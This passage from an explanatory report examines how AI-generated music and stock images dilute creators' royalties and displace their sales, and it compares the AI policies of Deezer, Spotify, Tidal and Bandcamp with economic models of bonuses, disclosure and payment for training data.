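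PMP Strategy also expected almost 90% of the streaming money that went to AI music in 2028 to come from human-made music. Only €1.4 billion of the more than €11 billion would be new revenue. On the stock-image platform, by contrast, only about a quarter of AI sales seem to have replaced human ones. A high replacement rate is more plausible for streaming because subscribers pay the same fee however much they play.

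PMP Strategy predicted that the largest change would be outside streaming, with AI supplying 57% of the music that businesses use in videos, advertisements, shops and social media by 2028. Its loss estimates for broadcasting and public places depend heavily on this prediction. Schlinger reports that television and radio income fell by about 3% in 2025. PMP Strategy had also predicted a fall, but this income was already weak, having returned to growth only in 2024. Income from concerts and background music rose by 7.7%, but the two are counted together, so a good year for concerts could hide a steep fall in what composers of background music earn.

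### The data that could settle the question

The best evidence would come from individual payment records that start before AI works became common. Researchers could use them to follow everyone who earned royalties or freelance fees in 2022, including those who later stopped earning. Distributors and collecting societies hold such records for music, and stock agencies do for images. Tax authorities could add data on income from other work, under strict privacy rules.

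Such records would make it possible to separate dilution from crowding out. Suppose a musician had 100,000 plays at $0.007 each and now has 90,000 plays at $0.0068. Their income has fallen from $700 to $612:

loss from the lower rate = 100,000 × $0.0002 = $20

loss from fewer plays = 10,000 × $0.0068 = $68

Neither amount is necessarily due to AI. Rates also fall when subscribers listen more, and most songs lose listeners as they age. To estimate AI's effect, the researchers would need to know what share of listening in each genre and country went to AI tracks. They could then use difference-in-differences to compare heavily affected genres, such as sleep music, with lightly affected ones, such as rock.

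Even this study couldn't detect very small losses, because musicians' incomes vary greatly from year to year. If the typical variation is 50% and each group has 10,000 people, chance could easily produce a difference of more than one percentage point between the groups. The study therefore couldn't detect a loss of 0.46%, the estimate for Deezer's pool, but it would easily detect the 9.2% loss calculated for background musicians on the assumption that AI tracks took all their plays from background music.

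## How platforms have changed their rules on AI-generated works

A platform can act against AI-generated works when somebody uploads them, when it chooses what to show people, or when it pays creators. Deezer, Spotify and Tidal have combined these approaches differently.

| Service | Uploads | What listeners see | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | No ban on AI tracks | Tags AI tracks and keeps them out of recommendations and editorial playlists | Nothing for plays it judges fraudulent |
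| Spotify | Removes spam and unauthorised voice clones | Keeps some tracks and AI artist profiles out of recommendations | No recording royalties for tracks with under 1,000 plays in twelve months |
| Tidal | Ban on fully AI-generated tracks from 9 December 2026 | "AI" badge since July 2026 | Nothing for fully AI-generated tracks since July 2026 |

Of the three, only Tidal refuses to pay for a track simply because AI made it. Spotify's minimum applies to all music, and the company still pays standard royalties on legitimate plays of AI tracks (Houghton, 2026, *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*).

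### Minimum plays

Spotify's 1,000-play minimum stops bulk uploaders from collecting a few cents on each of thousands of tracks. It doesn't require an AI detector, and the owner of an excluded track loses at most about $3 a year, which is what 999 plays would earn at $0.003 each.

The 1,000-play minimum excludes more human-made tracks than AI ones. In the Spotify study by Wu, Passananti and colleagues, about 21 million recent human-made tracks fell below it, compared with about 9 million AI tracks. A larger share of the AI tracks fell short, but there were far more human-made tracks overall.

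The minimum also treats musicians with the same total number of plays differently. A musician with 20 songs that get 900 plays each earns no recording royalties, while a musician with one song that gets 18,000 plays earns about $54. Spotify could avoid this by applying the minimum to an artist's total plays, but then an uploader with 6,000 AI tracks that get seven plays each would also qualify.

### A bonus for works that earn more

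*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* models a platform that pays a bonus on every work whose revenue passes a set threshold. Works below the threshold keep their normal share. The platform doesn't need to know which works are AI-generated.

The scheme depends on generators producing too much of some kinds of work and too little of others. Let p be the share of viewers who want a certain kind and q its share of all works on the platform. With the settings that the paper uses in its examples,

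creator's revenue from one work = creator's percentage × √(p / q)

Suppose half the viewers on an image site want pictures of common dog breeds and half want rare ones. A generator trained mostly on common breeds has filled the site, and only 20% of the pictures show rare breeds. The square root of the share of viewers divided by the share of pictures is 1.58 for rare breeds (√(0.5 / 0.2)) and 0.79 for common ones (√(0.5 / 0.8)), so a rare-breed picture earns twice as much. If the platform sets the threshold between the two amounts, only rare-breed pictures earn the bonus.

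The bonus makes it worthwhile to photograph a rare breed instead of generating a picture that will probably show a common one. As more people photograph rare breeds, viewers find more of what they want and the platform's revenue rises. The platform gains if the extra revenue exceeds the bonuses it pays.

In one simulation, a bonus raised the platform's revenue by 10% and its profit by 3%. With a lower threshold, the platform paid more creators, and revenue rose by 12% but profit by only 1%. The profit gain was larger when each new generator learned from what the previous one had left on the platform. After ten rounds, profit was 14% higher with the best bonus tested than with none, because without a bonus the generators drifted towards a style that few viewers wanted.

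The platform no longer has a reason to pay the bonus once the generator is good enough. In an example with two kinds of work, each wanted by half the viewers, the bonus was profitable when the generator made the scarcer kind 10% or 15% of the time. At 20%, the platform did best by paying no bonus and letting everyone use AI.

The main assumption is that AI works cost nothing to make, but uploaders can't easily steer the generator towards scarce kinds of work. If they can ask for a picture of a rare breed, high revenue is no longer a sign of human work. The model also allows each creator only one work, which rules out mass production. Somebody who generates thousands of pictures will get some rare breeds by chance and collect the bonus on them.

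The scheme is also vulnerable to fake plays, which the model leaves out. In the simulation, the bonus is larger than the revenue needed to qualify, so a work just above the threshold earns more than twice as much as one just below it. On a music service, this would give creators just below the threshold a strong reason to buy fake plays. Human creators who make the most common kinds of work get nothing from the scheme, although generators compete with them most directly.

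### Why uploads to Tidal continued without royalties

Tidal announced on 29 June 2026 that it would stop paying for music it identified as fully AI-generated. Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* says the payments ended that day, while The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music. Here’s how other streaming platforms compare* (2026) gives 15 July. Either way, the policy took effect well before the 90 days in which AI tracks made up 43% of deliveries.

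The likely explanation is that people don't upload music to Tidal alone. A distributor sends the same track to many services, usually for a flat yearly fee, so an uploader saves nothing by leaving Tidal out. What matters to them is

profit = income from all services − cost of making and distributing the tracks

Suppose the uploader who spends $125 a year on 6,000 tracks earns $200 from them, including $2 from Tidal. If Tidal stopped paying, the uploader would still make a $73 profit. They would lose money only if services that together pay more than $75 of the $200 stopped paying.

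Most AI tracks had no royalties to lose, since 96% of those Tidal had tagged got no plays in three months. Some uploaders may only have wanted to hear their song on a streaming service or send friends a link. Tidal's policy may have slowed the growth in uploads without stopping it, but this can't be checked because Tidal hasn't published comparable figures from before July.

The policy could still help musicians' pay even if uploads never fell. If Tidal leaves AI plays out of the total when it divides the royalty pool, other creators receive the whole pool. On the hypothetical service, they would regain about $32,000 a month if AI's share of listening matched Deezer's.

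### Tidal's ban

Tidal went further on 24 November, announcing that from 9 December it will reject fully AI-generated tracks and begin deleting those it already has. Robert Andersen, who runs the service for its owner, Block, said that tagging and demonetising AI music hadn't been enough, according to Giella (2026) in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*.

If the July policy already gave human creators all of Tidal's pool, the ban can't increase their total payout. It can only change each creator's share, for example when someone plays a human-made song in place of a deleted one. The ban also means that Tidal no longer has to store and index millions of tracks that nobody plays, and that listeners have fewer of them to search through.

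The ban may also reduce impersonation, which makes artists lose plays when fans click on a fake release. Tidal had already removed more than 65,000 tracks suspected of copying artists' names. That is far fewer than the 27 million tracks with an AI tag, but even one fake can harm the artist it imitates.

Reports differ on how many tracks Tidal will delete. Resnikoff (2026), in *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music*, gives roughly 27 million, the number already tagged, while Andersen estimated 29 million. New deliveries could explain part of the gap, since at 80,000 to 85,000 AI tracks a day, about 1.2 million would arrive between the announcement and 9 December.

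Even with a very accurate detector, Tidal could wrongly delete many tracks. According to Houghton, the 27 million tagged tracks are 6.3% of Tidal's catalogue, which implies about 400 million others. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.02% of those, the upper limit its maker gives, Tidal would delete about 80,000 human-made tracks. It could avoid most of these mistakes by exempting recordings released before music generators existed.

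A musician loses royalties from one small service when Tidal wrongly demonetises a track. If Tidal deletes the track, listeners there also lose access to it. Under the July rules in Tidal's *AI Policy*, musicians could report a mistake to the support team and explain how they had made the track. Boles points out that no news reports about the ban described an appeals process.

Tidal bans only recordings that are wholly AI-generated, so a song that a chatbot wrote and people performed can stay. In January 2026, Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, banned music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI, according to CMS's *AI-Generated Music* (2026). This wider ban covers more of what listeners might object to, but somebody has to judge what is substantial, and musicians who used AI for one part of a song are more likely to lose a release.

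AI releases on Bandcamp could crowd the search results and take sales from other music, which is also the danger on a stock-image site. They can't dilute a royalty pool because Bandcamp doesn't have one.

### Upload limits and identity checks

Other entry rules restrict how much someone can upload or whose name they can use. Platforms can enforce an upload limit without an AI detector, but it has to be much lower than Amazon's limit of three self-published books a day to curb mass uploading. A low limit can delay an honest musician who wants to release a large back catalogue, and a bulk uploader can get around it by opening more accounts unless the platform checks identities.

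Charging for each track would discourage bulk uploads without the need for such checks. If distributors charged $1 a track, a band would pay $12 to release a 12-track album, while someone releasing 6,000 tracks would pay $6,000 and need about 333 plays of each track to recover the fee. But distributors compete for customers and earn flat fees from people who upload in bulk, so they have little reason to introduce the charge unless streaming services require it.

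Spotify has focused on impersonation. It allows AI copies of an artist's voice only with the artist's permission, and it has given artists a tool to block AI uploads that appear under their names. Neither measure affects AI acts with invented names.

### Keeping tracks out of recommendations

Spotify said in October 2026 that it had excluded more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks from recommendations that year. That is more than the 42 million fully AI-generated tracks Deezer had detected by then, so Spotify's total probably includes spam that people made without AI.

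Giella reports that Spotify had also removed 75 million AI tracks. Music Business Worldwide reports that Spotify gave the same number in September 2025 for "spammy" tracks removed over the previous year. Giella is probably citing that earlier count, which is broader because spam need not be AI-generated.

When a platform excludes a track from recommendations, fewer people come across it by accident, but anyone who searches for it can still play it. This harms fans of AI music less than a ban does. Since 40% of Spotify's streams come from playlists and algorithms, a typical song that earns $700 would lose about $280 if Spotify excluded it by mistake. New musicians would lose more, because few people know to search for them.

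Houghton says Spotify finds low-quality tracks partly by how often people skip and report them. Skips are a poor guide for sleep and study music, because people leave it playing in the background and may seldom skip even a dull AI track. AI tracks may be replacing more human work in these genres than in others. Skips could also count against an unusual song by a person, which may put off many listeners before it finds the few who love it.

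Spotify also excludes artist profiles that it labels "AI Persona" or "Likely AI Persona", meaning the profile doesn't represent a real person. Musicians who perform anonymously or as cartoon characters seem most at risk of getting the second label by mistake. People who use AI tools but present themselves honestly can keep a verified profile.

Deezer's experience suggests that excluding AI tracks from recommendations is not enough to stop their share of plays from growing. That share at least doubled in nine months while Deezer had this policy. Much of the rise may have come from fraudulent plays by bots, which don't need recommendations to find a track. The share might also have grown faster without the policy.

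### When disclosure works

AI labels let listeners decide what to play, but many services rely on uploaders to disclose AI use. Apple Music has required record labels and distributors to tag AI use in new releases since March 2026. It lets them decide how much AI use requires a tag, according to *Apple Music Launches Mandatory AI Transparency Tags for New Content*. YouTube, which runs YouTube Music, requires uploaders to disclose AI use, while disclosing it in Spotify's song credits is voluntary.

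Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, modelled the choice between admitting AI use and hiding it. Let v be what an AI work earns if viewers don't know how it was made, and f the fraction of this that it still earns with an AI label. The platform's detector catches a hidden AI work with probability β. A creator who is caught keeps only a fraction k of what a labelled work would earn and pays a penalty P. Leaving out the platform's commission,

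income if disclosed = f × v

expected income if hidden = β × (f × k × v − P) + (1 − β) × v

Suppose an AI video would earn $100 without a label and $50 with one. The detector catches 60% of hidden AI videos, and creators who are caught get 20% less attention from viewers. Hiding the use of AI then earns $40 (20% less than $50) if the detector catches the video and $100 if it doesn't, or $64 on average. The creator will therefore hide it unless the penalty for being caught is more than about $23.

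The researchers then worked out that the platform profits from requiring disclosure only when AI works are moderately good and moderately cheaper to make than human ones. In that range, the rule discourages AI use mainly among creators whose audiences dislike AI. If AI works are very good, labels reduce viewing of works that earn the platform money. As AI improves, the most profitable penalty eventually falls to zero.

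In the model, disclosure always makes AI use more visible and lowers creators' total profit, but it improves the average quality of content only if AI works are worse than human ones. The profit result depends on the assumption that each work earns money independently, so human creators gain nothing when a label drives viewers away from an AI work. That assumption doesn't fit music streaming, where creators divide a pool. With a fixed pool, the money that AI tracks lost would go to other tracks.

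The results also depend on viewers valuing a work less once they see an AI label, which held mainly for pop listeners in the experiments by Friedrichsen and colleagues. Wu, Zhang and Mehra also assume that creators can clear wrongly flagged human-made work through a free appeal, but real appeals take time and some will fail.

Detection is much better for music than in the example. Deezer says its detector misses only 2 in 1,000 AI tracks. At that rate, the expected income from hiding the use of AI falls to about $40, so disclosing it is the better choice even without a penalty, unless the uploader knows how to alter the recording to fool the detector.

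Tidal's ban reverses this incentive. The service will automatically reject any track labelled as made entirely by AI, so an uploader who discloses this earns nothing there, while one who hides it has at least a small chance of getting the track accepted. Tidal can still punish distributors that deliver unlabelled AI music, and it said in June that it would begin enforcing their duty to identify it. The ban may therefore work best if distributors start running AI detectors themselves, which few seemed to do in late 2025.

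### Licensing deals and payment for training

Some record companies have begun to license their music to the makers of AI generators. Universal Music settled its copyright suit against Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Suno a month later. Both agreements provided for new, licensed versions of the generators. Universal and Udio planned to keep users' creations inside Udio's service, where they can't dilute the royalty pools of Spotify or Tidal. Suno generated nearly all the AI tracks that Tidal had tagged, so its output matters more for dilution.

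A licence fee gives the record company new income but doesn't determine what each musician gets. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* describes two ways to divide such money: by how much material each contributor supplied, which encourages bulk uploads, or by how much each work influenced the generator's output. A strict version of the second method, called Data Shapley, measures how much the generator improves when a work is added to different sets of training material. This can require retraining the generator many times, which is practical for a few large suppliers but not for millions of songs.

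The same paper describes a possible alternative, a statutory licence, under which the law allows AI developers to use works in return for payment. Negotiating with one owner at a time can leave out independent creators. The paper cites Christian Peukert's *The Economics of Copyright and AI*, a 2025 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, as a sign that the European Union is considering this option.

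### How payment can increase displacement

Paying creators for training data can reduce their sales even while it raises their income, according to *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026). The paper models a marketplace, such as a stock-image site, that sells human-made works and also lets customers generate their own with AI. The model has two creators, one of whom makes better work. The platform sets one price for both creators' works and another for AI works.

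1. The generator needs both creators' works as training data, and a creator who leaves takes that data away.
2. If the platform doesn't pay for data, a creator stays only as long as sales cover the cost of taking part. The platform therefore keeps the price of human-made works low enough for the weaker creator to sell some.
3. If the platform shares its AI revenue with creators, the weaker one will stay without any sales. The platform can then raise the price of human-made works and move customers to the generator.

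The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its examples, with 1,000 customers and the model's units of value read as dollars.

| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a human-made work | $0.35 | $0.63 |
| Price of an AI work | $0.55 | $0.55 |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 49 | 0 |
| Customers of the better creator | 349 | 75 |
| Customers who use AI | 602 | 925 |
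| Income of the weaker creator | $5 | $76 |
| Income of the better creator | $37 | $90 |
| Platform's profit before its own costs | $429 | $389 |

The generator's quality and cost are the same in both cases, and only the price of human-made work changes. Both creators earn more, while customers who prefer human-made work are worse off. In this example, the platform would pay for data only if the law required it.

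The result depends on the platform setting both prices and needing creators to stay. If the platform could keep using creators' work after they left, it would have no reason to protect their sales, so payment wouldn't remove any protection. A statutory licence could have a similar effect if creators couldn't withdraw their works. Luo and colleagues describe the European Parliament's 2026 position as combining payment with a right to opt out.

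The weaker creator also regains some sales if the generator is poor enough that customers need considerable effort to get a suitable result. With the table's values, that effort would have to offset about two-thirds of what an AI work is worth to the customer.

The creators' large gains also depend on there being only two of them. Each gets half of the creators' share of AI revenue, even if one contributes much less to the generator's quality. On a real platform, an equal split would attract thousands of new contributors, and the payment to each would shrink.

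The model fits a music service less well, because listeners don't pay for each song separately. A service that owned a generator could still favour the generator's output in recommendations, and musicians who earned money from their data might have less reason to leave in protest.

### Spotify's covers and remixes tool

Spotify has made deals for a tool that will let subscribers use AI to make covers and remixes. Artists who release music through the distributor Believe or its subsidiary TuneCore can choose to take part, according to a headline on Hypebot. A remix tool avoids the hardest problem in paying for training data, because Spotify knows which song the subscriber started from and can pay its owners for each use.

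The opt-in determines whose songs subscribers can use, but how much the owners earn depends first on whether the tool brings in new money. If 50,000 of the hypothetical service's 1 million subscribers paid an extra $3 a month for it, and 70% of that went to rights holders, they would receive $105,000 a month. That is 1.5% of the existing pool and over three times what AI tracks currently take from it in the Deezer-based estimate.

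If subscribers pay nothing extra for the remix tool and remixes earn money from the same royalty pool as other songs, rights holders as a group gain nothing unless the tool attracts or keeps subscribers. Owners of often-remixed songs would gain at the expense of other rights holders, including musicians who refused to take part. Even a popular song might earn no more than before if people played its remixes instead of the original.

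The amount an artist receives then depends on their contract. If the $105,000 were split between recordings and songwriting like Spotify's other payouts, $84,000 would go to recordings. At the average royalty rate that major labels paid their UK artists in 2021, performers would be credited with about $22,000 of that. Self-releasing artists could keep nearly all of their share after fees. An artist who still owes a label for an advance might agree to remixes but receive no cash from them for years.
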